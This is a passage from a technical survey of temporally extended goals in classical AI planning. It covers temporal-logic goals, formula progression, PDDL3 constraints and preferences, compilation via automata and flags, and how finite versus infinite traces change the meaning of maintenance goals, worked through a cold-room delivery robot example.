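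The maintenance goal maintain-over(φ, t_b, t_e) requires φ to be true from time t_b to time t_e. Haddawy and Hanks divide this period into intervals during which the relevant quantity stays constant and, under suitable assumptions, add up the intervals' values. A partly successful attempt therefore still receives some value.

Suppose the cold room must stay below −18 °C for an hour, and delivering the crate warms it above that limit for ten minutes. If the maintenance goal is scored by the fraction of time spent below the limit, it scores 50/60, or about 0.83. With a weight of 0.8 on the delivery and 0.2 on the temperature, delivering scores about 0.97 and staying outside scores 0.2, so the robot delivers. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the scores are 0.85 and 0.9, so it stays outside. Under a dont-disturb rule for the temperature, it would stay outside in both cases. With a weighted sum, a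 sufficiently valuable goal can outweigh any damage that has a finite penalty, and the robot is not penalized for damage the user left out of the function.

The formula also assumes that the value of satisfying one goal does not depend on whether the agent satisfies another. If a truck is useful only when it is loaded and fuelled, the user has to combine the two conditions into a single goal.

Haddawy and Hanks partly answered the objection that a planner must examine every plan. Because the utility function consists of separate parts, a planner can calculate upper and lower limits on the utility of an unfinished plan and discard it if another plan is certain to be better. They described two planners that do this. PYRRHUS handled soft deadlines and resource costs but assumed that the effects of actions were certain, while DRIPS handled uncertainty but could only refine abstract plans it had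 been given. They called their evidence of efficiency preliminary.

Most planning researchers kept the simpler definition of success. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed the AI planning conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if the goal was true at the end.

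## 1996 to 1998: a goal as a set of acceptable state sequences

In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza proposed a planner whose goals are conditions on the whole trace. In the journal version, *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (1998), a goal is a formula of temporal logic, and a plan is correct if the formula is true of its trace.

Temporal operators can refer to states arbitrarily far in the future, but a plan ends after finitely many actions. Bacchus and Kabanza therefore treat the last state as repeating forever, which they call *idling* the final state. If p is "the crate is in the cold room", the delivery's values for p, 00011, become 00011111… Every goal formula is then either true or false of every finite plan. In a model where only the agent changes anything, the final state would persist once the agent stopped, but idling also alters the meaning of some formulas.

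### Familiar goals as formulas

Their language is metric interval temporal logic, which is LTL with time bounds. Each action has a duration, so each state in the trace has a time, and an operator can include a time interval. For example, ◇[0,10]p means that p is true at some moment within the next ten minutes, and □[0,60]p means that p is true throughout the next hour. Operators without an interval have the same meaning as in LTL.

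The language covers ordinary final-state goals and the two rules that Weld and Etzioni had introduced in 1994, dont-disturb and restore:

| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| p at the end (classical goal) | ◇□p |
| p within ten minutes (deadline) | ◇[0,10]p |
| do not disturb p | p → □p |
| restore p | p → ◇□p |
| shut each door x that the robot opens | ∀x □(¬open(x) ∧ ○open(x) → ○◇¬open(x)) |

The formula for doors applies whenever a shut door becomes open, so the robot need not shut a door that was open at the start. The formula does not specify who opened the door, so it expresses "each door that the robot opens" only because nobody else in the model opens doors.

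A formula with quantifiers can constrain later states based on which objects met a condition in the initial state. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, give the example ∀x (ontable(x) → □ontable(x)), which requires everything that is on the table at the start to stay there. The robot may still remove anything it adds to the table afterward. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb uses the same comparison with the initial state.

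Formulas can also combine into longer instructions. *Search Control in Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (Kabanza and Thiébaux, 2005) describes a care robot that must find Mrs Smith, stay with her on the way to the bathroom and then get her a coffee. If it meets the nurse in a certain corridor while looking for Mrs Smith, it must give the nurse a message. A condition on the last state could require that Mrs Smith has her coffee, but it would not by itself require the robot to walk with her or speak to the nurse.

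### Formula progression

Bacchus and Kabanza use *formula progression* to check plans before they are complete. A planner that checked only complete plans would waste most of its time on plans that had gone wrong at the first step. Formula progression splits a formula into a part about the current state, which the planner evaluates immediately, and a part that the remaining states must satisfy.

Let P(f) be the formula that remains after the current state. These are the rules without time bounds, as Bacchus and Kabanza give them in their 2000 article:

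| Formula f | P(f) |
|---|---|
| no temporal operator | TRUE if f is true in the current state, otherwise FALSE |
| ¬g | ¬P(g) |
| g ∧ h | P(g) ∧ P(h) |
| ○g | g |
| □g | P(g) ∧ □g |
| ◇g | P(g) ∨ ◇g |
| g U h | P(h) ∨ (P(g) ∧ (g U h)) |
| ∀x g | P(g) for every object x, joined by ∧ |
| ∃x g | P(g) for every object x, joined by ∨ |

The planner simplifies the result as it goes. For example, TRUE ∧ g becomes g, and FALSE ∧ g becomes FALSE. The rules for quantifiers require a finite set of objects, because the planner writes out every instance.

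Suppose the owner of the cold room wants the door to stay shut until the robot is holding the crate, and wants the robot to shut the door if it opens it. Let D stand for the door rule, □(¬open ∧ ○open → ○◇¬open). The whole requirement is then (¬open U holding) ∧ D. If the robot picks up the crate and then opens the door, progression through the first three states gives:

| State | What remains for the rest of the trace |
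|---|---|
| ∅ | (¬open U holding) ∧ (open → ◇¬open) ∧ D |
| {holding} | (open → ◇¬open) ∧ D |
| {open, holding} | ◇¬open ∧ D |

In the first state, the robot is not holding the crate but the door is shut, so the until formula remains. D also remains because it is an "always" formula, and since the door is shut, it adds a condition for the next state. If the door is open then, it must be shut again at some point. This condition is written open → ◇¬open, without the two "next" operators.

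In the second state, the robot is holding the crate. That satisfies the until formula, which disappears. The door is still shut, which satisfies the condition from the previous step, and D adds the same condition for the next state.

In the third state the door is open. What remains is ◇¬open, an obligation to shut it, together with D for any later opening.

If the robot opens the door first, "holding" and "¬open" are both false in the resulting state {open}. The until formula therefore becomes FALSE ∨ (FALSE ∧ …), which simplifies to FALSE. This makes the whole conjunction FALSE, so the planner discards every plan that begins by opening the door. Only two actions are possible in the initial state, opening the door and picking up the crate, so this single test removes one of the two branches.

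This pruning never discards a plan that satisfies f. Bacchus and Kabanza prove that a trace satisfies f from the current state onward exactly when it satisfies P(f) from the next state onward, so if P(f) is FALSE, no continuation can satisfy f.

For a time-bounded formula, the planner also subtracts the duration of each action from the time bound. If the next action takes one minute and p is still false, ◇[0,10]p becomes ◇[0,9]p. Once the bound falls below zero, the formula is FALSE, so the planner can discard a plan that has missed its deadline.

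Weld and Etzioni had rejected temporal logic partly because proving that actions are harmless would take too much computation. Progression avoids such proofs because it only evaluates a formula on the states a candidate plan produces. For a formula without quantifiers, each step takes time proportional to the formula's length. By contrast, deciding whether an LTL formula is true of all traces is PSPACE-complete.

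The drawback is that progression fails to prune some plans that can no longer satisfy the goal. Suppose the goal includes ◇□¬damaged, the robot has just damaged the door, and no action can repair it. Progression keeps ◇□¬damaged after every step because a later repair would still satisfy it, and the rules don't check whether a repair is possible. The stricter □¬damaged becomes FALSE in the first state with a damaged door. Bacchus and Kabanza suggest that users who foresee such a dead end can add a formula that prohibits it.

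### When the search ends

A classical planner stops when the goal is true in the current state. Here the planner instead checks whether the remaining formula would be true if the current state repeated for ever. This *idling test* is easy to compute because, when all later states are the same, □f, ◇f and ○f are each true exactly when f is, and f U g is true exactly when g is.

If the requirement in the example also includes the delivery itself, ◇□crate-in, the formula that remains after the robot carries the crate in is ◇¬open ∧ D ∧ ◇□crate-in. The idling test fails at this point because the door would stay open. After the robot shuts the door, the test succeeds and the planner returns a plan with four actions: pick up the crate, open the door, carry the crate in, shut the door. The crate is still in the gripper at the end because the formula doesn't require the robot to put it down.

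Planners usually save work by abandoning a path that returns to a state it has already visited. With temporal goals, that would discard correct plans. Suppose the goal is to test a door by opening it and then shutting it, ◇(open ∧ ◇¬open). The only sensible plan ends in the state where it began, but the remaining formula has changed. At the start it was the whole goal, and after the door is opened it is ◇¬open ∨ ◇(open ∧ ◇¬open), which passes the idling test as soon as the door is shut. The planner must therefore compare pairs of a state and a remaining formula, and a path has looped only if both are the same as before.

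The idling test also limits which goals the planner can achieve. Kabanza and Thiébaux give the example of a robot that must patrol two rooms indefinitely, going to each after it has been in the other. Stopping in either room violates the formula, so no finite plan is correct and the planner reports failure. Their 2005 extension returns plans that include a sequence the robot repeats forever.

### The robot-rooms experiments

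Bacchus and Kabanza introduced a small planning domain of rooms and corridors in which a robot opens and shuts doors and carries objects. A user can reduce the planner's search by adding a *search-control formula*, which describes traces worth exploring. The planner abandons an unfinished plan as soon as progression shows that the plan violates the formula.

Goal formulas define which plans are correct, while search control uses the same logic and progression algorithm to prune the search. In the blocks world, for example, a useful control formula forbids taking apart a tower that already agrees with the goal. A plan that breaks this rule is wasteful but still correct. A badly chosen control formula can make the planner miss every solution.

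Kabanza and Thiébaux later ran experiments in an equivalent of the robot domain with four rooms, two corridors and seven objects. Its control formulas require the robot to keep doors open unless the goal states otherwise, to pick up only objects that it needs to move or hold, and to release an object only at its destination. One task was to move an object to another room and leave it there, a classical goal of the form ◇□p. With control formulas, their planner found a six-action plan in 0.04 seconds on a 2 GHz computer. Without them, TLPlan, Bacchus and Kabanza's planner, took 5.88 seconds and returned a plan with 2,448 steps. Both plans are correct, because the goal formula only separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones and does not rank the acceptable ones by length.

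Control formulas usually refer to the goal, as the rule about towers does. By 2005, TLPlan disabled them for temporally extended goals, because such goals have no fixed set of goal states to refer to. Kabanza and Thiébaux worked around this by extracting a series of ordinary goals from the temporal goal during the search.

In *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, Baier and McIlraith (2006) used finite automata to translate temporal goals into classical planning problems. Their method was consistently faster than TLPlan on standard benchmarks, often by orders of magnitude. It also automatically keeps track of past events that a modeller would otherwise have to record by hand with extra facts, such as *left* for a crate that has left the cold room.

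### Are constraints only more goals?

Weld and Etzioni treated dont-disturb and restore as constraints on how an agent pursues its goal, and gave each a fixed priority relative to that goal. Bacchus and Kabanza disagreed and treated both as additional goals, which the user joins to the main goal with "and".

A good argument for this is that the planner needs only one language and one test of correctness, and searches for a trace that satisfies every requirement at once. Weld and Etzioni's two-phase method could miss a tidy plan if its first phase chose a plan that rams the door. A complete search for ◇□crate-in ∧ (¬damaged → ◇□¬damaged) finds the plan that opens the door by its handle.

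Now suppose the handle is broken, so the robot can only get in by ramming the door, and nobody can repair the damage. No trace satisfies the conjunction, so the planner finds no plan and the door stays intact. If the rule about damage is a dont-disturb rule, Weld and Etzioni wanted this outcome. But if it is a restore rule, they wanted the robot to deliver the crate anyway and leave the damage.

The formula cannot express this difference in rank. A ∧ B is true of exactly the same traces as B ∧ A, so the order of the parts doesn't show which matters more. If the parts conflict, no trace is acceptable, whichever part the user would have given up. The user also cannot write "restore the door if that is compatible with the delivery", because compatibility depends on what other plans exist, and a formula of linear temporal logic describes only one trace at a time.

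To rank restore below the goal, Bacchus and Kabanza use replanning. The planner first tries the full conjunction, and if that fails, it drops the restore rule and tries again. This gives the intended result, but it puts the ranking in the procedure that calls the planner, not in the goal. Replanning can also be slow. Progression never reduces ◇□¬damaged to FALSE, so the planner may have to visit every reachable pair of state and formula before concluding that no plan exists. With ten restore rules and no ranking among them, there are 1,024 possible combinations of rules to keep. Weld and Etzioni's second phase, which takes the clean-up goals one at a time, needs less computation but may miss a better combination.

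Replanning during execution can also defeat a restore rule. Suppose the rule "shut → ◇□shut" requires the robot to leave a door shut if it was shut at the start, and a new order arrives while the door is open. If the planner evaluates the rule afresh from the current state, "shut" is false, so the rule is satisfied and the robot may leave the door open. Progression prevents this because the remaining formula still contains the obligation to shut the door.

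*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) covers this situation for goals in LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces) and environments that can respond to the agent in different ways. The agent must satisfy its original goal counting from the beginning and the new goal counting from now. One of the paper's two methods progresses the original goal through the history so far and conjoins the result with the new goal. Progressed formulas can grow exponentially, but De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the smallest automaton for a progressed formula is never larger than the one for the original. Their faster method therefore builds each automaton once and reuses it. Both methods can determine whether the old and new goals conflict, but De Giacomo and colleagues leave choosing which goal to give up for future work.

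Some recent systems help a person make that choice. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses *minimal unsatisfiable subsets*, sets of goals that cannot all be achieved together although any smaller subset can, and *minimal correction subsets*, the smallest sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. With the broken handle, the delivery and the undamaged door form a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Removing either goal is a minimal correction, and logic alone does not determine which one to remove.

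Another approach is to state the ranking separately. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner for autonomous vehicles that takes a list of temporal formulas in strict order of priority. In its example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, so the car must either cross the lane boundary or stop making progress. The planner minimises violations of the most important formula first and uses each lower one only to break ties. To do this with an ordinary optimiser, it scores each violation as a whole number and combines the scores into one. With two formulas scored from 0 to 15, for instance, it could multiply the more important score by 16 and add the other, so that even the worst violation of the less important formula counts for less than a one-point violation of the more important one.

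## 2005 to 2026: constraints as a separate part of the planning language

Bacchus and Kabanza's temporal goals needed a planner written for them. PDDL, the input language of most planners, gradually gained conditions on what happens during a plan. In PDDL2.1 (2003), Maria Fox and Derek Long added two features that depend on more than the final state. A *plan metric* is an expression for the planner to minimise or maximise, such as fuel used or total time, so two plans with the same final state can differ in value. An *over all* condition must hold while an action is running, but need not hold before or after. If carrying the crate into the cold room takes a minute, the condition `(over all (open))` requires the door to stay open for that minute.

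*Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) introduced a separate block in the problem file, called `:constraints`, for conditions on the whole trace. Gerevini and Long designed PDDL3, the new version of the language, for the 2006 planning competition.

### The operators

In PDDL3 a plan produces a sequence of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, and each state has a time. If the plan's actions have no duration and happen one after another, the time is the number of actions so far. Earlier versions called a plan valid if Sₙ satisfied the goal. In PDDL3 the whole sequence has to satisfy it, and the goal may use these operators:

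| Operator | Condition on the sequence |
|---|---|
| (at end p) | p is true in Sₙ |
| (always p) | p is true in every state |
| (sometime p) | p is true in at least one state |
| (within t p) | p is true in at least one state up to time t |
| (at-most-once p) | the states where p is true, if any, form one unbroken stretch |
| (sometime-before p q) | whenever p is true, q was true in an earlier state |
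| (sometime-after p q) | whenever p is true, q is true in the same state or a later one |
| (always-within t p q) | whenever p is true, q is true in the same state or at most t later |

Two further operators, hold-during and hold-after, require p to be true during a given period or after a given time.

The operator names can be misleading. The constraint (sometime-before p q) requires q to hold before p does, so no plan can satisfy it if p is already true in the initial state S₀. The operator at-most-once counts uninterrupted stretches in which a condition holds rather than individual states, so a door that stays open for an hour counts as having been open once.

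These operators cover all four readings of "make it the case that p" from the first section. "Sometime p", "p at the end" and "always p" each have their own operator. For "reach p and keep it from first arrival", the user combines (at end p) with (at-most-once p). If p is true in only one stretch and that stretch includes the last state, p stays true from the moment it first becomes true.

### The cold room with constraints

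Suppose the owner wants the crate in the cold room and out of the gripper, and also wants to limit how much warm air gets in:

```
(:goal (and (crate-in) (not (holding))))
(:constraints (and
   (sometime-before (open) (holding))
   (at-most-once (open))
   (always-within 2 (open) (not (open)))))
```

The robot must pick up the crate before it opens the door, open the door only once, and shut it at most two actions after opening it. Here are two candidate plans:

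| Time | Plan A | State | Plan B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | ∅ | – | ∅ |
| 1 | pick-up | {holding} | pick-up | {holding} |
| 2 | open-door | {open, holding} | open-door | {open, holding} |
| 3 | carry-in | {open, holding, robot-in, crate-in} | carry-in | {open, holding, robot-in, crate-in} |
| 4 | close-door | {holding, robot-in, crate-in} | put-down | {open, robot-in, crate-in} |
| 5 | put-down | {robot-in, crate-in} | close-door | {robot-in, crate-in} |

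Both plans end in the same state, which satisfies the goal. Both also satisfy the first two constraints, since the robot is holding the crate at time 1 and the door opens only once, at time 2. In plan A the door is shut again at time 4, two actions after it opened. Plan B is invalid because the door is not shut until time 5, one action too late. A planner that checked only the `:goal` line would accept both plans.

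### Goals, rules and means

A condition without an operator means "at end". In LTL a bare proposition refers to the first state, so `(crate-in)` would require the crate to be inside at the start. Gerevini and Long departed from LTL so that existing problem files would keep their meaning. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb compares later states with the first one, and this convention makes such comparisons harder to express. To require that everything on the table at the start stay there, the modeller has to add an unchanging fact, say *on-table-at-start*, for each such object and require that every object with this fact always be on the table.

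Constraints may also appear in the domain file, where they apply to every problem in that domain. Gerevini and Long had in mind legal requirements and operating procedures, which every valid plan must respect even though they are not physical limits. The modeller can therefore write "no opening on hot days" as a rule instead of encoding it as a precondition of open-door. The separation is only syntactic, because formally a planner adds the domain's constraints to the goal. *BNF Description of PDDL3.0* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) calls the constraints "additional goals that must be satisfied by any valid plan". PDDL3 therefore treats constraints as more goals, as Bacchus and Kabanza did. The separate block still helps when no valid plan exists, because the user can delete a rule and rerun the planner to see whether that rule was the obstacle.

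PDDL3's constraints apply to states, not actions. Gerevini and Long acknowledged that constraints on actions would be valuable, but left them out of this version. If ramming a door and turning its handle have the same modelled effects, no PDDL3 constraint can forbid one and allow the other. Gerevini and Long also left out "until" and did not allow one operator inside another, partly to reduce the work for competitors. As a result, the language cannot directly express their own example of a rover that must go to the charger when its energy is low and stay there until it is recharged.

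Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, filled the gap about actions by applying PDDL3's temporal operators to the actions in the plan. A specification can then forbid ram-door by name, even if the model doesn't represent damage. Bonassi and colleagues also wanted to give planners advice that speeds up the search, and found that the same advice helped less when written as state constraints for two leading planners. Micheli and Scala, in *Temporal Planning with Temporal Metric Trajectory Constraints*, also constrain the timing of actions, for uses such as production plants where items must go through precisely timed steps.

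A ban on ram-door does not prevent damage from a kick-door action that a colleague adds later. The state constraint `(always (not (damaged)))` does, but only if the colleague lists the damage among the action's effects.

### Preferences and prices

So far every constraint has been hard. PDDL3 makes a condition soft with the keyword `preference` and an optional name. Violating a preference never makes a plan invalid. It affects only the plan metric, where the expression `(is-violated name)` counts the preferences with that name that the plan violates. The user multiplies this count by a weight and adds the result to the other terms in the metric.

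Suppose the robot can reach the cold room through a packing hall where people work, using 4 units of fuel, or around the building, using 9. The owner would prefer the robot to stay out of the hall and sets the price of a violation at 10:

```
(:constraints (preference avoid-hall (always (not (in-hall)))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* w (fuel-used))
                     (* 10 (is-violated avoid-hall))))
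```

Here w is the price of a unit of fuel. The route through the hall costs 4w + 10 and the detour costs 9w. At a price of 1 these come to 14 and 9, so the robot takes the detour. At a price of 3 they come to 22 and 27, so the optimal plan goes through the hall, even though nothing about the hall or the people in it has changed. The two routes cost the same at a price of 2.

In Gerevini and Long's own example, a worker has three jobs to finish and would like a coffee break, company during the break and time to review a paper. Each hour adds 5 to a plan's penalty, and breaking the three preferences adds 2, 4 and 1 respectively. The best of the three plans they compare also breaks preferences. It takes four hours and satisfies none of the three, for a total penalty of 27, while the plan that satisfies all of them takes eight hours and has a penalty of 40.

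For a preference to always outweigh fuel or time, its weight must be larger than any possible saving, and Gerevini and Long point out that it may be impossible to work out how large that is. They suggest bounding the fuel or time term instead. If T is the total time and every plan takes at least one unit of time, the metric "violations + 1 − 1/T" ranks every plan that satisfies the constraint above every plan that breaks it, and uses time only to break ties. This works because 1 − 1/T is at least 0 and always less than 1, so no saving in time can make up for a violation.

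When the lower-priority penalties are counts of violations, their maximum is known, so weights are enough. PDDL3 can therefore express the order of priority that Weld and Etzioni wanted. The dont-disturb rules can be hard constraints, the delivery a preference with weight 11, and each of the ten restore rules a preference with weight 1. Breaking all ten restore rules then adds a penalty of 10, less than the 11 for failing to deliver. This puts the ranking in the problem file, whereas Bacchus and Kabanza had to leave it to the program that called the planner. But because the delivery is now only a preference, a plan with no actions is also valid, so the planner has to look for a good plan and not just a valid one.

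A robot that crosses the hall six times also gets the same penalty for breaking avoid-hall as one that crosses it once. To make the penalty reflect the number of violations, the user can write a separate preference for each worker or door, which the planner counts separately. The user can also put the preference in an action's precondition, and the planner then counts each time the action breaks it.

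### The 2006 competition

The 2006 competition concentrated on soft goals and soft constraints. Gerevini and Long's *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* describes one of its domains, in which trucks buy goods at markets and bring them to depots. Stock is measured in levels from 0 to 4, and for each type of goods three yes-or-no preferences combine to produce a graded penalty. The penalty is 0 if the final stock is at level 4, 8 at level 3, 10 at level 2, 12 at level 1 and 30 at level 0.

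Most of the preferences about how the trucks achieve the goals carry much smaller penalties. Visiting a market more than once adds a penalty of 1 for each truck and market, and having two trucks at the same market adds 2. Gerevini and Long explain that in this problem the way of achieving the goals generally matters less than achieving them. Two constraints on the order of storage are exceptions, with penalties of 13 each, because the problem requires a balance between certain goods. The organisers chose all these weights, and different weights would have made different plans optimal.

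Few planners supported the new features. HPlan-P, built by Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, won the track on preferences without clock times, according to *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019). Thirteen years after the competition, Percassi and Gerevini listed HPlan-P, MIPS-XXL (also from 2006) and the later LPRPG-P as the most prominent planners that supported PDDL3 preferences. Most other planners still expected a goal about the final state, so researchers looked for ways to translate constraints into such goals.

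### Translation through automata

A machine with three states can track progress toward the earlier goal of testing a door, ◇(open ∧ ◇¬open). It starts in q₀ ("not opened yet"), moves to q₁ ("opened, not yet shut") when the door is open, and moves to q₂ ("done") when the door is shut again. It then stays in q₂.

Baier and McIlraith build such a finite automaton from the temporal goal and add one fact to the planning domain for each of its states. Definitions in the translated domain update these facts after every action. For example, q₂ is true now if it was true before, or if q₁ was true before and the door is now shut. The new goal is for an accepting state of the automaton, here q₂, to be true at the end. The warehouse looks the same before and after the test, but the enlarged state contains q₀ before it and q₂ after it.

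The translation lets a planner use a heuristic to guide its search. Fast planners estimate how far a state is from the goal, typically by ignoring the delete lists of actions and estimating how soon the goal facts could appear. A temporal formula provides no such facts, and formula progression discards bad plans without steering the search towards something that must eventually happen. On 64 problems in three domains, the translation combined with an ordinary heuristic planner solved 60, while TLPlan solved 35, even though Baier and McIlraith had given TLPlan additional hand-written advice. They did not find the result surprising, since TLPlan's search was blind.

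In the worst case, the automaton is exponentially larger than the formula. For the goal of visiting ten rooms in any order, a single automaton needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each possible set of visited rooms. Ten automata with two states each can track the same goal, so Baier and McIlraith split such goals into their parts. In their tests, the number of automaton states never exceeded the length of the formula.

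### Translation through flags

PDDL3's operators are simple enough to handle without automata. Percassi and Gerevini add at most two facts for each preference. A *violated* flag for (always p) starts false, and any action that makes p false sets it to true. For (sometime p), the flag starts true unless p already holds, and any action that makes p true sets it to false. For at-most-once and sometime-before, a second flag records whether a condition has been true.

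In the translated problem, after the last real action, the planner must take one more action for each preference. It can *collect* the preference at zero cost, but only if the violated flag is off, or *forgo* it at a cost equal to the preference's weight.

*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, by Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, presented TCORE, a translation for hard constraints. TCORE uses *regression*, which computes what must be true before an action for a formula to be true after it. For `(always p)`, it adds this condition to the action's preconditions. With the constraint `(always (not (damaged)))`, the condition for ram-door is "false", because the door is damaged afterwards whatever was true before, so the translated ram-door can never run.

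A careful modeller could have written the same precondition by hand, but the translation checks every action automatically.

### Goals that look backwards

*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) obtains a small translation by using formulas that are evaluated in the last state and refer to the past instead of the future. Yp means that p was true in the previous state, and p S q, "p since q", means that q was true at some point and p has been true in every state after it. These operators can be used to define "once p" and "always so far p". An ordinary goal that p be true in the final state is written as p.

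Suppose the goal is that the crate is inside and the door has stayed shut since the last temperature check: crate-in ∧ (¬open S checked). The planner need not remember the whole trace to evaluate it, because ¬open S checked is true now exactly if

- *checked* is true now, or
- the door is shut now and ¬open S checked was true in the previous state.

One extra fact that stores the previous value is enough. In general, the translation needs at most one extra fact for each "yesterday" or "since" in the goal, so the number of extra facts grows at most linearly with the goal's length. The same translation works when actions have several possible outcomes. In that setting, worst-case planning time is doubly exponential in the length of the goal for LTLf goals and singly exponential for pure-past goals.

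The two logics can express the same goals, but the best known algorithms for converting one into the other can make a formula triply exponentially longer, so a user benefits from the past-time logic only if the goal is easy to state in terms of the past to begin with. Suprun, Elimelech and colleagues (2025) also object in *TIDE* that the translated problem is one large search that gives a heuristic planner little guidance. Their method picks a promising path through the automaton and gives each step to an ordinary planner as a separate *reach-avoid* problem, in which the planner must reach a given condition while staying within the allowed states. If a step is impossible, the method raises its estimated cost and tries another path.

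### Constraints on many objects

TCORE first *grounds* the problem, writing out every action for every combination of objects. With 100 blocks, an action that lifts a tower of two blocks becomes 9,900 actions. The two translations in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) avoid this step by keeping the variables. LiftedTCORE applies regression to the general form of each action. LCC adds the same checks to all actions. It detects a violation one action late and then blocks the plan from continuing, so it needs a special final action to check the last state.

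They tested the translations on 280 problems from the seven domains of the most recent planning competition, half of them with quantified constraints, and gave the planner LAMA 30 minutes for each problem. LTL-C is Baier and McIlraith's translation.

| Translation | Solved, all 280 | Solved, the 200 that LTL-C supports | Average actions after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | 246 | 173 | 8 |
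| TCORE | 245 | 173 | about 21,000 |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 | 165 | 7 |
| LTL-C | 158 | 158 | – |

Much of the gap between LTL-C and the rest comes from two domains whose actions LTL-C does not support. LCC and LiftedTCORE produce far smaller files than TCORE and take under a tenth of a second on average, compared with about five seconds for TCORE. This did little to increase the number of problems solved, partly because LAMA grounds the problem anyway. TCORE did best on an older set of problems with hundreds of constraints each, because the lifted versions put every constraint that might matter into every general action, and LAMA handles the resulting preconditions poorly.

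### Histories stored in the state

One could argue from these translations that final-state goals are sufficient. Every PDDL3 constraint without clock times, and every LTLf formula, becomes a condition on the last state once the state records the right information about the past. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, planning with deterministic actions is PSPACE-complete for LTLf and pure-past goals, as it is for ordinary goals. On this view, STRIPS users could already express these goals by choosing a richer state.

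The argument is correct about which plans a planner can find. But the added facts describe the plan's history, not the current state of the warehouse. A camera can show that the door is shut, but not whether the robot has opened it twice. If the robot loses its record halfway through a delivery, it cannot recover that record by observing the warehouse. Two identical warehouses can therefore require different actions, depending on what the robot has already done.

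TCORE's translation also removes the domain file's distinction between forbidden and impossible actions, so anyone deciding whether to allow an exception must check the original constraints.

A larger state also does not make the specification more complete, because the automata and flags record only what the formula mentions. The constraints on the cold room specify when the door must be shut, and the translated problem tracks this correctly. If the robot knocks over a shelf on the way, the translation adds no fact about the shelf, and the plan remains valid.

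## What "keep p true" means when plans end and worlds change

A plan has a last action, but an instruction to keep the crate in the cold room has no end time. In LTL, time has no end either, because Pnueli developed his approach for programs that keep running. Anyone who uses LTL to judge a finite plan must therefore decide what happens after the last action. Planning researchers have tried repeating the last state forever, ending the trace at that state, and looking for a plan that never ends.

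### Repeating the last state or stopping there

Bauer and Haslum (2010), in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, analyse idling, Bacchus and Kabanza's convention of repeating a plan's last state forever. They show that idling preserves the laws of LTL. An idled trace is an infinite trace, so two formulas that agree on all infinite traces also agree on all idled ones.

Idling also makes some other formulas equivalent. Suppose a robot shuttles forever between the cold room and the loading bay, and let p mean that it is in the cold room and q that it is in the loading bay. Then ◇□(p ∨ q) is true because the robot is always in one of the two places, but ◇□p ∨ ◇□q is false because it never settles in either. On an idled trace, the two formulas always have the same truth value because the robot stays in one place throughout the endless repetition.

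For the same reason, no idled trace satisfies a goal that requires endless change, such as □◇open ∧ □◇¬open. Even PDDL3 can express this goal, using one *sometime-after* constraint that requires the door to be shut at some point after it is open, and another that requires it to be open at some point after it is shut. Bauer and Haslum prove that recognising such goals is PSPACE-complete, as satisfiability is for ordinary LTL. The effort depends only on the goal, so a user can run the check before planning starts.

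Under the second convention, the trace ends. Baier and McIlraith used a logic of this kind in 2006, and it has been called LTLf since a 2013 paper by Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi. "Eventually", "always" and "until" keep their meanings but refer only to states up to the last one. "Next" has two versions. The ordinary version, ○p, is false in the last state because there is no next state. The *weak next* is true there because it requires p only if there is a next state.

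Bauer and Haslum prove that idling and stopping give the same truth value to every formula without "next". With "next", the values can differ. Let p be "the crate is in the cold room", and suppose a modeller writes the rule "once the crate is in, it stays in" as □(p → ○p). On infinite and idled traces, this is equivalent to □(p → □p). On a finite trace, it forbids the delivery, because each state where p is true must be followed by another where p is true, and the last state has no successor. The modeller needs the weak next here.

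### Two maintenance goals that become one

On infinite traces, ◇□p and □◇p express versions of the two kinds of maintenance goal, keeping p true and restoring it whenever it fails. On a finite trace, both formulas mean "p is true in the last state". Number the states from 0 to n:

- □◇p requires that for every position i, p is true at some position from i to n. For i = n, the only such position is n itself, so p must be true there. Conversely, if p is true at n, then n serves for every i.
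- ◇□p requires a position i such that p is true everywhere from i to n. This includes n. Conversely, if p is true at n, choose i = n.

Idling gives the same result, because neither formula contains "next". Under either convention, both formulas require only that a finite plan end with the crate inside. A planner that returns finite plans therefore cannot distinguish an owner who wants the crate to stay inside from one who would accept its being taken out and brought back forever.

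Bauer and Haslum also mention a stricter rule from *runtime verification*, the monitoring of programs while they run. Under this rule, a plan is valid only if its goal remains satisfied however the trace continues. The delivery plan is valid for ◇p, since nothing later can change the fact that the crate was once inside. No finite plan is valid for ◇□p, because a worker might carry the crate out afterwards, a possibility that the idling assumption excludes.

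### Plans that never end

If a goal requires endless activity, the planner can return an infinite plan. In *Computing Infinite Plans for LTL Goals Using a Classical Planner*, Patrizi, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2011) use plans with a finite sequence of actions followed by a second sequence that the agent repeats forever. Researchers call this shape a *lasso*. Kabanza and Thiébaux had produced such plans earlier with a special search procedure, whereas Patrizi and colleagues need only one call to an ordinary planner.

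The method first translates the goal into a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The translated planning problem tracks the state of this automaton along with the state of the world. It adds an action, *loop*, which the planner must use exactly once, when the automaton is in an accepting state. This action stores the complete current state of both, and the new goal is to return to that state after at least one more real action. The agent can then repeat the actions in between forever, so the finite plan describes an infinite one.

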